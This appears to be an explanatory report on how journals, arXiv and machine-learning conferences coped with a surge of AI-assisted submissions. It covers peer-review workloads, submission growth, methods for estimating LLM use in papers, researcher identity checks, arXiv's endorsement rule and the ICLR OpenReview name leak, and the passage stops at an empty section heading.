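# How Scholarly Publishing Responded to Generative AI, and What Courts, Regulators and Standards Bodies Can Learn from It

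## How did scholarly publishing decide what to let in before 2022?

Researchers use scholarly publishing to put their findings on record and to decide which findings deserve attention. They describe their research in papers. In peer review, experts in the same field read a paper before publication and advise on whether to accept it. Universities hire and promote people based on the resulting record, and governments and companies act on it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, generative AI (software that creates text, code or images on request) has made papers and reviews much easier to produce, and submissions have grown quickly. Understanding why this caused so much trouble requires knowing how the system worked before.

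Gatekeeping means deciding which submissions an institution will consider, publish or act on. In scholarly publishing it happens at venues, meaning any journal, preprint server or conference that takes submissions. The organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, say reviewers judge separately whether convincing evidence supports a paper's main claims and whether its finding is new and important. The first judgment is mostly objective but can take a lot of work, while the second depends on a research community's taste.

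### Who decides, and at what point

Journals are the oldest kind of venue, but peer review became their norm only after the Second World War, partly because the volume of research had grown, according to *Peer-review in a world with rational scientists* (2010); Einstein was not familiar with it. In the usual sequence, described in *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, an editor first looks at the manuscript and either rejects it or sends it to experts, who write reports. The editor then rejects the paper, asks for a revision or, in rare cases, accepts it as it stands. A revision may lead to further rounds.

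A desk rejection is a decision by editors or organisers to reject a paper for breaking a rule or plainly falling short, either without peer review or in spite of it. Journals do much of their sifting this way. According to *Inside Nature* (2022), the editors of *Nature* and its sister journals assessed 67,380 manuscripts in 2021, sent 10,165 to reviewers and accepted 4,477, so about 85% never reached a reviewer. Ordinary journals desk-reject a smaller share. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated that of 100 typical submissions, 45 are desk-rejected, 25 are rejected after review and 30 are accepted, though they admit these figures are speculative.

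Desk review is also the stage where a single person has the most discretion. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes the typical desk rejection as one editor's quick decision, often based on the title and abstract, using soft criteria such as novelty and fit. When several editors of the same journal independently screened the same submissions, they agreed only modestly.

A rejected paper often appears in another journal. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* draws on authors' answers about 10,580 published papers. Those rejected at least once had been submitted to 2.42 journals on average and had taken 478 days to appear. Rejection therefore often delays publication, and reviewers at the next journal may repeat the same work. For this reason, Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Desk Rejection Decisions*, worry about editors who send weak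 papers to review, because each one that reviewers then reject lengthens the "rejection cascade".

A preprint server is a public archive that posts papers before peer review after a light check. The best known is arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg set up in 1991 and which now serves physics, mathematics and computer science. Volunteer moderators decide whether a paper may appear, without reviewing it in full. Unlike at a journal, a paper goes up if the moderator does nothing. According to arXiv's page for *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator typically checks ten papers a day in about ten minutes. In early 2022, according to Scientific American, roughly 200 moderators covered some 150 subject categories and up to 1,200 submissions a day. They put about 6 percent on hold and rejected about 2 percent. Under arXiv's endorsement rule, an established author also had to vouch for a new one,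 unless the newcomer's academic affiliation was enough.

In computer science, and above all in machine learning, conferences are a main place of publication, whereas in most fields they are places to give talks. The largest conferences are run by a hierarchy of volunteers. Program chairs organise the event, and below them area chairs, who are senior reviewers, each oversee a batch of papers. NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020) describe the workload at one leading machine-learning conference. Each area chair handled around 20 submissions, each reviewer handled four to six, and each senior area chair supervised about seven area chairs. Papers were due by 5 June. Area chairs nominated desk rejections later that month, reviewers had under three weeks in July, authors replied in August, and decisions went out on 25 September. Neither reviewers nor area chairs knew who the authors were. When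 submissions rise, a conference with a fixed date cannot let its queue grow as a journal can, so it must find more reviewers or accept less thorough reviews.

### The two errors

Stricter standards usually keep out more bad papers but also turn away more good ones, and venues have struck the balance differently. Ginsparg told Scientific American that arXiv's moderators always lean towards acceptance, since science should correct itself later. They have still turned away respectable work. In 2014 they rejected a paper by students of the Geneva physicist Nicolas Gisin, and a peer-reviewed journal published a modified version the next year. In 2021 they rejected one by Chao-Yang Lu and Jian-Wei Pan, two prominent quantum physicists, and a physicist who examined it independently could not see why.

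Conferences have approximated their own error rates by having papers reviewed twice. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) report in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* that the organisers gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the duplication. The committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of the papers, compared with the 35.1 percent expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 percent, while a rejected paper had a 14.9 percent chance of being accepted by the other committee. A 2014 run of the experiment had given nearly the same figures, although submissions had since grown more than fivefold, so size alone had not made the decisions noisier.

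These numbers measure disagreement, which is not quite the same as error, because neither committee's verdict can be taken as the correct one. When chairs looked back at the split decisions, they called the paper borderline in 48 percent of their responses. Still, the experiment shows that a conference's decision on a middling paper depended a good deal on luck before language models wrote submissions, so it would be unfair to hold later measures to a standard of accuracy that venues had never met.

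### What the system took on trust

Most academic publishers required little more than a working email address from anyone who wanted to submit or review a paper, according to *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report from STM, the publishers' trade association. They did this partly out of habit and partly on the principle that independent scholars and researchers at small institutions, many of whom have no institutional address, should be able to contribute. But anyone can create an address on a free email service. When STM asked 12 publishers how fraudsters got into their systems, fake addresses of this sort were the most common method reported. The sample was small and the answers were informed guesses, but they fit the known cases.

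Their list of the most frequent and serious abuses included authors who suggest fake reviewers. Many journals invite authors to suggest reviewers for their paper. A dishonest author names a plausible expert but supplies an email address that the author controls. The editor's invitation then goes to the author, who writes a favourable report. In July 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from one engineering journal, the *Journal of Vibration and Control*, after it uncovered a ring of fake reviewers. One researcher had opened accounts under several aliases, each with its own email address, and had reviewed his own paper at least once.

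That ring served its members, whereas a paper mill is a business that produces and sells fraudulent papers or authorships at scale. Mills were well established before 2022. According to STM, mills have built false identities elaborate enough to survive careful scrutiny, and mills and dishonest individuals have together driven a steep rise in retractions. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time, according to a *Nature* count that STM cites. Investigations take months or years, so many of those papers probably predate ChatGPT.

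Editors and reviewers also took the research on trust. Reviewers read a written account of an experiment and judge whether the conclusions follow, but they seldom see the laboratory and rarely rerun the analysis. A competently fabricated study can therefore pass review while an honest but muddled one is rejected.

Finally, the system relied on unpaid reviewers. Aczel and colleagues estimated that researchers wrote about 21.8 million reviews for journals in 2020. At six hours each, that comes to some 130 million hours, and the work done in the United States was worth about 1.5 billion dollars at academic salaries. Reviewers were already becoming harder to recruit. Across six journals in ecology and evolution, the proportion of invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015, according to a study cited by Achim (2026) in *The Verification Bottleneck*.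 Bergstrom and Gross (2026) point out in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* that journals mostly don't pay reviewers, so they can't raise wages to attract more, as an employer short of workers could.

Artificial intelligence conferences ran short of reviewers early and began changing their procedures. In 2020 NeurIPS for the first time required all authors to agree to review if asked (Synced, 2020). The same year the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) received 5,147 submissions to its main track and put a quick screening stage before full review. IJCAI's *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase* records that 4,804 papers entered that stage and that the organisers assigned seven or ten senior committee members to each, so the screening itself took considerable effort.

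### Effort as a filter

Through all this, venues had a protection that nobody had designed. A plausible paper took a long time to write.

Suppose that a paper takes its author 200 hours to produce and that three reviewers spend 5 hours each on it. An author who did nothing else for a working year of 1,800 hours could submit nine papers, which would take 135 hours to review. The time needed to produce papers therefore limits how many reviewers receive. If a paper took only 2 hours to produce, review would make up almost nine-tenths of the total work, and the same author could submit 900 papers a year, enough to keep seven or eight reviewers busy full time.

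These numbers are rounded but realistic. *Monetary Equivalent Value (MEV) of a Published Article in Psychology* reports that thirteen surgeons who accounted for their time on 171 published studies gave a median of 177 hours per study for the whole team, with a range of 29 to 1,287. In a 2016 survey, the median time spent on a review was 5 hours. For papers that take little effort to write, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a demonstration that produced three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each, all below the warning thresholds of plagiarism-detection software.

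The surgeons spent only 22 percent of their time, about 39 hours, preparing the manuscript. Someone who invented the results could skip most of the other work, so faking a paper took closer to one working week than to five. This helps explain why paper mills could make a business of it.

Effort influenced who submitted as well as how much. An author gains from writing a paper only if the chance of acceptance, multiplied by the value of a publication, exceeds the effort of writing it. If a publication is worth 1,000 hours of work to someone and the paper takes 200, writing it makes sense only if the chance of acceptance is above 20 percent. If the paper takes 2 hours, any chance above one in 500 is enough. Bergstrom and Gross work out a related model for papers that already exist, where authors weigh the burden of submitting, including the delay in publishing elsewhere. Authors have some private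 sense of how good their work is, and those with weak papers stay away from top journals, which does part of the sorting before an editor sees anything. But extra submissions can exhaust the good reviewers and make reviews less accurate, which encourages more authors to submit weak papers and increases submissions further.

Editors could also learn something about an author from the effort in a paper. Achim builds a mathematical model in which researchers know the quality of their own work and the editor sees only how ambitious a submission looks. Ambitious work takes more effort for weaker researchers, so ambition helps the editor tell authors apart. As papers become easier to produce, ambition becomes easier to imitate, and past a certain point the amount of verified knowledge stops rising and may fall, even if the editor does everything right. This result depends on the model's assumptions,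 but there is evidence for the signal itself. Across three preprint repositories, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that among papers written without a language model, more complex writing was associated with a better chance of later publication in a peer-reviewed venue. The association reversed among papers written with one.

The effort a paper took to write was never a fair signal of its quality. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after language editing, though it notes that editing can also make a contribution easier to assess. An author with good results but poor English, or with no colleague to polish a draft, could lose out for reasons unrelated to the research. The effort required kept out many bad papers and some good ones, but nobody counted how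 many of each.

Any replacement has to be judged on whether it reduced the load on reviewers and moderators or the number of bad items that got through, and on whom it wrongly excluded. A venue can do well on one test and badly on the other. Steinn Sigurdsson, arXiv's scientific director, defended endorsement to Scientific American as "better than nothing" against a stream of pseudoscience, but it could wrongly exclude newcomers who had sound papers and knew no established author to ask.

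## How much did submissions grow, and how much of that is due to AI?

Generative AI increased submissions by making papers easier to write, although submissions were already rising for other reasons.

arXiv has the longest record. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. September 2025 brought about 26,000, according to Singh (2025), an ethnographer who interviewed arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg. Growth therefore ran at about 10 percent a year until 2024, then at 26 percent, then at 55 percent. The 40,363 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. In October, the first month of a new cap on submissions per author, the total rose again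 to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while those to its other categories together roughly doubled, 闻乐 (2026) reported in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The figure is often misreported. Gault (2026), on the news site 404 Media, attributed the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole, which has about 40 categories. Had all of computer science grown that fast, arXiv's total would have far more than doubled. Part of the rise in cs.AI may also be papers that would once have gone under machine learning, since authors choose their own category.

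Conference submissions also grew quickly. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, up from about 11,600 the year before. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). These totals count some papers more than once, because authors often submit a rejected paper to the next conference. Journals seldom release running totals of submissions, so the evidence about them comes mostly from the papers they publish.

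| Venue | Period | Submissions | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, September only | 2016 to 2024 | 9,869 to 20,569 | 10% |
| arXiv, September only | 2024 to 2026 | 20,569 to 40,363 | 40% |
| NeurIPS, main track | 2020 to 2025 | 9,467 to 21,575 | 18% |
| ICLR | 2025 to 2026 | about 11,600 to 19,525 | 68% |

### Where the extra papers came from

Some of this growth would have happened without generative AI. NeurIPS submissions had already grown more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, and the organisers of the 2025 conference say its topics keep widening, with people joining from fields as different as statistical physics and psychology. On arXiv, another two years of growth at the old rate of 10 percent a year would have brought about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. The actual number was about 15,600 higher, and this excess made up nearly two-fifths of the total.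 The excess is a rough estimate, and AI may not account for all of it, since machine learning was already attracting more researchers.

Honest authors working faster account for another part. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* found that researchers who took up language models went on to post 36.2 percent more papers on arXiv (excluding the AI subfields), 52.9 percent more on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8 percent more on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences. These are associations, and people may take up a writing tool just when they have a lot to write. If every arXiv author had sped up by 36.2 percent, the 24,700 submissions would have become about 33,600, still 6,700 fewer than arrived. Those 6,700 are not a count of junk, because the models are much better now than when that study was done and may have sped up honest work by far more than 36 percent.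 Avasthi (2026), in a blog post attacking arXiv's cap, describes researchers who now get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results.

People also produce papers in bulk with little or no research behind them. arXiv complains of "thin papers of narrow scope", "salami" papers that slice one study into several, and dense text written by AI. engrXiv (2025), an engineering preprint server, says such submissions overwhelm its volunteers and cost it money for hosting and registration when they get through. At PsyArXiv, a psychology preprint server, some suspicious papers look like the work of paper mills, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in *AI Content is Tainting Preprints* (Price, 2025).

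arXiv's own people describe the culprits differently. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that "a relatively small proportion of authors" send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so that other people's papers wait for days or weeks. Ginsparg told Singh that the surge comes mainly from new submitters and that long-standing contributors have not gone bad. Both may be right, a year apart, but they point to different remedies. A limit per author does little about thousands of newcomers who each send one paper, and a check on newcomers does nothing about an established author who sends ten. Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author per month across open repositories, which fits Dietterich's account. It would also fit honest researchers working faster.

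Chatbots have made it easier for newcomers to produce and submit a paper. While hiking, Ginsparg and his son asked one how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, and without any technical content from either of them, it produced an abstract, a formatted paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv.

### What arXiv's rejection rate adds

Moderators rejected about 2 percent of submissions in early 2022. According to Singh, the rate had been low and stable for years, then climbed sharply from 2023. Sigurdsson told CERN Courier (2026) that the rate was still up by July 2026 and that the number of papers held back for a closer look had risen even faster. The rejection rate rose from 2 or 3 percent to about 10 percent, according to secondhand accounts of a report in *Nature*.

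If 10 percent is right, arXiv would have turned away about 4,000 of September 2026's submissions, roughly a quarter of the 15,600 above the old trend, so most of the extra papers got through. Getting through is weak evidence of quality. A moderator who spends a minute on a paper used to be able to tell whether its author knew the field, but Ginsparg now finds that the abstract and single paragraphs can look reasonable in a paper whose argument fails when someone tries to follow it. The rejection rate also depends on the rules. Since the end of October 2025, arXiv has generally refused survey and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference has already accepted them, which would raise rejections even if the papers had not changed. That rule can't explain the rise that Ginsparg charted, which ended a month earlier.

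### Estimating AI use across thousands of papers

Software that checks individual papers for AI writing makes too many mistakes to reliably count the papers AI helped write. Researchers instead estimate the share across a whole collection, mostly in one of two ways.

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore". In the excess-vocabulary method, researchers extend a word's pre-ChatGPT trend forward and attribute any use above it to AI. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applies this method to PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical papers. On the old trend, 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained the word "these", but 50 percent did. AI must therefore have touched at least 17 percent of them, and probably more, because some of the abstracts it edited would have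 contained the word anyway.

A little algebra tightens the estimate. Let *p* be the share of unassisted papers that contain the word, *r* the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and *b* the share of all papers that had AI help. The share observed, *q*, is then a weighted average:

*q* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *br*, which gives *b* = (*q* − *p*) / (*r* − *p*).

Nobody knows *r*, but it can't exceed 1, so *b* is at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). For the word "these", that minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues pool many such words and check whether a paper contains any of them. With a large enough pool, almost every assisted paper contains at least one, so *r* is close to 1 and the minimum is a fair estimate of *b*. On simulated collections where *b* was known, their estimates were within 2 percentage points. For full papers, the method gave 52 percent for 2024 and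 89 percent for December 2025.

Older studies that measured only the simple gap produced far lower estimates. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, found a surplus of about 730,000 papers in 2024, just over 12 percent of the world's output.

To fit a mixture model, researchers generate text with a language model, measure how often each word appears in it and in human text, and find the blend of the two that best matches the collection. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, do this sentence by sentence within each paper and cite earlier tests with errors below 3.5 percent. Liang, Manning, Zou and co-authors (2025) applied a model of this family to 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and estimated up to 22 percent AI-modified text in computer science,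 against at most 9 percent in mathematics and the Nature journals. The method's weakness is that its estimates depend on which language model and prompt the researchers choose to generate the machine text. Two teams that studied computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18 and 35 percent.

Excess vocabulary avoids that problem, but it can overestimate AI use when papers get longer. Saad and Ting (2026) showed this in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* by running the pooled-word calculation on ten ordinary astronomy words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which there is no reason to expect language models to overuse. The result should have been zero but was 51 percent, because the median astronomy paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. This casts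 doubt on the 89 percent estimate for full biomedical papers, but not on the general picture. Holzwarth and colleagues had also tested random passages with a fixed length of 255 words, and for December 2025 they still estimated 68 percent for passages from Discussion sections and 32 percent for passages from Methods.

Saad and Ting count telltale words relative to a paper's length, and they use 392 papers that declare AI help to learn how often such words appear in assisted papers. Assisted papers used them at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026, partly because authors learned to avoid "delve". Allowing for this decline, they estimate that 20 percent of astronomy papers were AI-assisted in 2024, 54 percent in 2025 and 87 percent in the first half of 2026. The 2025 estimate is uncertain. It never fell below 36 percent under other assumptions, and it could be as high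 as 80 percent.

These percentages include papers whose authors only used a chatbot to fix the grammar in a single section, so they don't measure how many papers a machine wrote or how many would not exist without AI. Much of the use looks like help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 37 percent for 2025 in countries where most people speak English natively and 72 percent elsewhere, with Britain at 28 percent and South Korea at 85. Even if nearly every paper in a field used AI, it could be responsible for only a small part of that field's growth.

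### Does AI use mark a weak paper?

Polished prose is no longer a sign of a good paper. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* found that, among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex or promotional language were less likely to be published later. It also warns that editors who can't trust the writing may rely on an author's reputation and university instead, which would hurt the outsiders whom AI writing help was supposed to benefit.

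Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*. They examined 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that AI assistance is not simply a sign of lower quality. However, all of these articles had been accepted by PubMed-indexed journals, so the sample leaves out the papers editors rejected, where bulk-produced papers should be most common.

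Some of those papers do get into journals. Large public health surveys hold hundreds of variables on thousands of people, and anyone can download them. An author picks one possible cause and one disease, runs a standard regression, and writes up the result if it is statistically significant. With 100 causes and 100 diseases there are 10,000 pairs to try, and at the usual threshold about 500 would look significant even if no real link existed. Suchak and colleagues (2025), writing in *PLOS Biology*, counted single-factor papers based on the American survey NHANES and found about four a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. When they corrected the papers on depression for the number of tests involved, only about half of the links remained significant. They could not show that AI wrote any particular paper, but the timing is consistent with AI use, and the method is easy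 to automate. The flaw was in the statistics, so an editor could not have spotted it from the quality of the prose.

Rejecting every paper that shows signs of AI help would be a clumsy remedy. By Saad and Ting's estimate, it would have excluded almost nine in ten astronomy papers from the first half of 2026. Nearly all the astronomers who declared AI help said they had used it for grammar, clarity or other language editing, which has little bearing on whether their results are right.

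## Does checking who people are keep bad submissions out?

A venue that can no longer judge a paper by its prose can look at who sent it. Identity checks can establish that a person exists, belongs to an institution and has published before, but someone who passes them all can still submit a worthless paper. The checks therefore help only indirectly, by shutting out people who depend on false names and making everyone else answerable for what they send.

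STM's 2024 report on identity separates trust that an account belongs to the person it names from trust that this person is a genuine researcher. It compares the first to the PIN that proves a bank card is yours, and the second to your credit history. If a publisher can have only one, STM prefers a verified person with no record to an impressive record that nobody can tie to a person, because the publisher then at least knows whom to hold responsible.

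How much identity checks help depends on how many bad submissions come from people who lie about who they are. In STM's survey of 12 publishers, the second most common method, after fake addresses, was for dishonest people to use their own email address. These people would pass an identity check without lying, and so would many customers of paper mills, who pay to see their own names on a paper. People can also use their real names to send arXiv thin papers written by a chatbot.

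### How the publishers' framework works

In March 2025 STM released a draft Researcher Identity Verification Framework for consultation, which it presented in *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*. Publishers and editorial software makers decide whether to follow it.

A publisher starts by assessing risk, because some subjects attract more fraud than others and some roles give a fraudster more power. The corresponding author, who handles the submission and answers for it, needs more checking than a co-author. Reviewers need checking too, because they can sway a decision. Editors need the most checking, because they can decide whether many papers are published.

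The publisher then offers several ways to pass the check. STM judges each method by whether it confirms the person's identity, gives evidence of academic work and makes it possible to hold the person accountable for cheating. A free email address does none of these.

| Method | What it shows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Free email address | Someone controls the inbox | Anyone can create one |
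| Institutional email address | An institution gave this person an inbox and can trace its use | Does not show the person's role, and some researchers have none |
| Login through the institution | The institution recognises the user and can investigate misuse | Many institutions lack the technology, and some withhold the user's name |
| ORCID profile with trust markers | Named organisations confirm a job, grant, paper or review | Newcomers have few markers |
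| Passport or driving licence check | The person is who they claim to be | Shows nothing about research, costs money and is intrusive |
| Phone or video call | Staff can question the person directly | Takes too long to do for everyone |

Institutional login works much like signing in to a website with a Google account. The journal sends the user to their university's login page, where the university checks the password and then tells the journal that the user belongs there. Universities often withhold the user's name for privacy, so the journal may learn only that someone from that university signed in, and that person could be a former student.

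ORCID is a non-profit organisation that gives researchers a permanent identifying number and a profile page. Anyone can register, so a profile alone proves little, and fake accounts with services such as ORCID or Google came third in the publishers' ranking. A trust marker is a profile entry added by an organisation instead of the researcher. A university might confirm that it employs the person, or a journal that the person has reviewed for it. A dishonest organisation could add false entries, but ORCID would know where they came from and could delete them and expel the organisation.

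Next the publisher weighs the evidence by a consistent standard. The framework is meant to give every honest researcher a way to pass. Someone without an institutional account can use trust markers instead, someone with neither can show a passport, and the last resort is a call from the journal's staff. STM's firmest recommendation is that a free email address should no longer be enough by itself. Publishers also feed information back, for instance by adding trust markers for their reviewers, which makes the next journal's check easier.

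### False reviewers, editors and co-authors

Identity checks are most clearly useful against fake reviewers, because that fraud requires a false identity. An author can't supply a free email address in a real expert's name if the journal writes only to addresses issued by the expert's university. The author would then have to steal a university account or set up a web address that convincingly imitates a university's. STM's publishers had seen both, though they ranked stolen institutional accounts eighth out of ten methods. That ranking probably reflects how easy free addresses are to use, and stricter checks would push some fraudsters towards the harder methods.

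Fraudulent guest editors can do more damage. Many journals hand a themed issue to an outside researcher, who chooses the reviewers and decides which papers get in, so a fraudster in that role could accept a paper mill's output in bulk. STM's publishers counted fraudulent applications for this role among the most common and serious abuses. Journals appoint far fewer guest editors than they receive papers, so even a video call to check each one's identity is practical.

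Checking the identity of the person who submits a paper does not verify the co-authors, because the submitter types in their names. Sigurdsson told CERN Courier in July 2026 of several cases in which an outsider had posted a paper to arXiv and listed an entire research collaboration as authors without telling it. arXiv treats this as serious misconduct and generally refers it to the submitter's institution, which works only if the submitter has one. Journals could ask every listed author to confirm, from a verified account, that they agreed to be on the paper. STM adds that checking co-authors early gives evidence about the submitter.

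### What publishers had adopted

Publishers have done little identity checking so far. In April 2026, Tim Lloyd reported on the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that most editorial platforms still accepted personal email addresses as proof of identity and made few or no other checks. Lloyd belongs to the STM group behind the framework and runs a company that sells identity services. His interest in wider adoption makes his admission that little had changed more credible.

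He gives several reasons. A few large software providers serve most journals and change slowly, and smaller publishers cannot upgrade without them. Publishers have also spent their money on tools that look for plagiarism, manipulated images and AI text, which he compares to mopping the floor while the pipe is leaking. STM warned in 2024 that a journal that checks identities may lose authors to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

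At a webinar in November 2025, IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many journals, and ChronosHub, a company that makes publishing software, gave talks on putting the framework into practice. ChronosHub's slides, *Trust Through Verification* (2025), describe a design in which verification is optional at first, authors earn badges for completing it, and unverified authors can still work on drafts. The company calls the effect on research integrity "still a hypothesis". An optional check is a sensible way to learn what honest authors will accept, but fraudsters can skip it.

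Lloyd argues for small steps because paper mills create identities in bulk for almost nothing, so even a modest extra cost per identity could make the business unprofitable. This is plausible for mills that invent their reviewers, but less so for mills whose customers are real academics. The argument also depends on forgery staying expensive, and STM expects AI to make false identities easier to build. Hylke Koers, STM's chief information officer, is more cautious. According to The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science*, he accepts that no framework can eliminate fraud and hopes to make it harder to commit and easier to trace.

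### arXiv asks newcomers for a sponsor

arXiv did change its rules. Since 21 January 2026, according to Jones (2026), a journalist who covered the change for *Science*, an institutional email address no longer exempts first-time submitters, who now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. In mathematics, arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page still allows automatic endorsement, but only for someone who has an institutional address and has also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

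Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that fraudulent submissions were rising and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. He said the rule was mainly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. A university email address had become a poor filter because universities give one to every student.

Unlike an email address, an endorsement shows that someone who knows the field is willing to vouch for the newcomer. But this is far from a review, because endorsers don't have to read the paper in detail or verify that it is correct. arXiv asks them to know the person or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject area. It keeps endorsements private, so an endorser risks little public embarrassment over a bad one, although arXiv can revoke their right to endorse.

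The rule also moves work from moderators to endorsers. Monperrus, a researcher who says generative AI has brought him more endorsement requests, has published a three-step procedure for handling them. He asks for a LinkedIn-verified profile and a draft of the paper, then runs the draft through an AI review. This is in effect his own identity check and desk review, and other endorsers may use quite different ones or none. At least one astronomer turns down every request for lack of time.

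The outcome for a newcomer depends partly on whom they know. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor, but an independent researcher may have to write to strangers, and arXiv discourages writing to many of them at once. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for a disability accommodation and being told "we cannot make exceptions". The writer had proposed that arXiv hold such papers for review by its own staff or moderators. That would be fairer to newcomers, but it would return the work to the people the rule was meant to relieve.

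Submissions to arXiv kept rising after the change and set new records in September and October 2026, but they might have risen further without the rule. arXiv's monthly totals do not separate newcomers from established authors. To tell whether the rule worked, one would need to know how many first-time authors submitted before and after January, and how many of their papers moderators rejected. It would be harder to find out how many sound researchers gave up looking for an endorser, because arXiv has no record of papers that were never submitted.

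Still, the totals show that the rule was not enough, and by October arXiv had also limited how many papers anyone could submit. One likely reason is that endorsement happens only once. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Sigurdsson says that new authors get a closer look, while an established author whose papers have caused no trouble can usually expect the next one to pass. If Dietterich is right that a small group of authors sends many weak papers, most of those authors will already have been endorsed.

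### Names and track records at ICLR

ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers while they judge a paper, but publishes the names once the process ends, even if the paper was rejected. The policy long predates ChatGPT, but ICLR's organisers now consider it especially valuable. They argue that anyone who asks others to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their name to it publicly.

arXiv once relied on the same pressure. Sigurdsson recalls that its early users were professional researchers who posted a paper only when they were ready, because colleagues would notice a bad one. Public naming deters people who have a reputation to lose, so it should work best on established researchers who are tempted to send in half-finished work. It does much less to a newcomer who needs one acceptance and has no standing to damage, and nothing to someone using an invented name. ICLR's submissions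 still grew quickly with the policy in force. Because the policy was there all along, nobody can say how many more there would have been without it.

ICLR has also published some of the best figures on whether an author's record predicts the quality of a paper. At the 2026 conference, about 20 percent of submissions had no author on the list of reviewers, which the organisers treat as a sign that none of the authors was qualified to review. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of the others. Reviewers weren't supposed to know who the authors were, so the gap is unlikely to be just deference to famous names.

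Even at half the acceptance rate, this group produced many sound papers. If it made up 16 to 20 percent of the papers that went to review, it supplied 8 to 11 percent of those accepted, or roughly 450 to 600 of the 5,355. The conference would have lost all of them if it had turned away everyone without a record. The range is wide because ICLR's figures don't fully agree. If a quarter of the group's papers were desk-rejected, that would be nearly 1,000 papers, but ICLR counted only 779 desk rejections in total, perhaps because it left out papers that broke the formatting rules.

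For 2027, ICLR chose to limit papers without an experienced author instead of banning them. The limit gives newcomers a reason to add an experienced researcher who did none of the work, and the organisers acknowledge that some researchers may offer their names. Favouring people with a track record makes their names more valuable, much as the demand for publications created a market for authorship.

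### The OpenReview leak

A venue that knows who everyone is also has to keep that information safe. ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website that stores the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs and hides them from one another. In late 2025, when authors began replying to their reviews, a flaw appeared in the interface that other software uses to read OpenReview's data. Three weeks later, someone used the flaw to collect and release the names linked to a large share of the ICLR 2026 submissions.

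ICLR began receiving reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion almost immediately, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. Because the flaw had existed for three weeks, the organisers couldn't be sure which changes in that time were honest. They returned every score to its value before the authors' replies, stopped the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair. The new area chairs had to read what reviewers and authors had written and estimate how the discussion would have ended, and the organisers gave them considerably more time for this.

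The overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of earlier years, which the organisers took as a sign that the remedy had worked. This is weak evidence, because the overall pattern could look normal even if many individual papers got a different result. Authors who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score now depended on a stranger to notice. ICLR banned community members who had made threats or tried to collude, and it rejected their papers, but many of the cases came from people outside its community, over whom it had little power.

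The leak caused all this by exposing only names. Someone who stole passport scans from a publisher could also use them for fraud outside academia, and a researcher living under a hostile government might have more to fear than an angry author. STM asks publishers to collect as little data as possible, and a publisher could leave document checks to a specialist company and keep only the result. This would keep the documents out of the publisher's database, though the researcher would have to trust a company as well as a journal. The leak is also a reason to treat reviewers differently from authors, because an editor needs to know who a reviewer is but the authors don't.

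### What honest researchers pay

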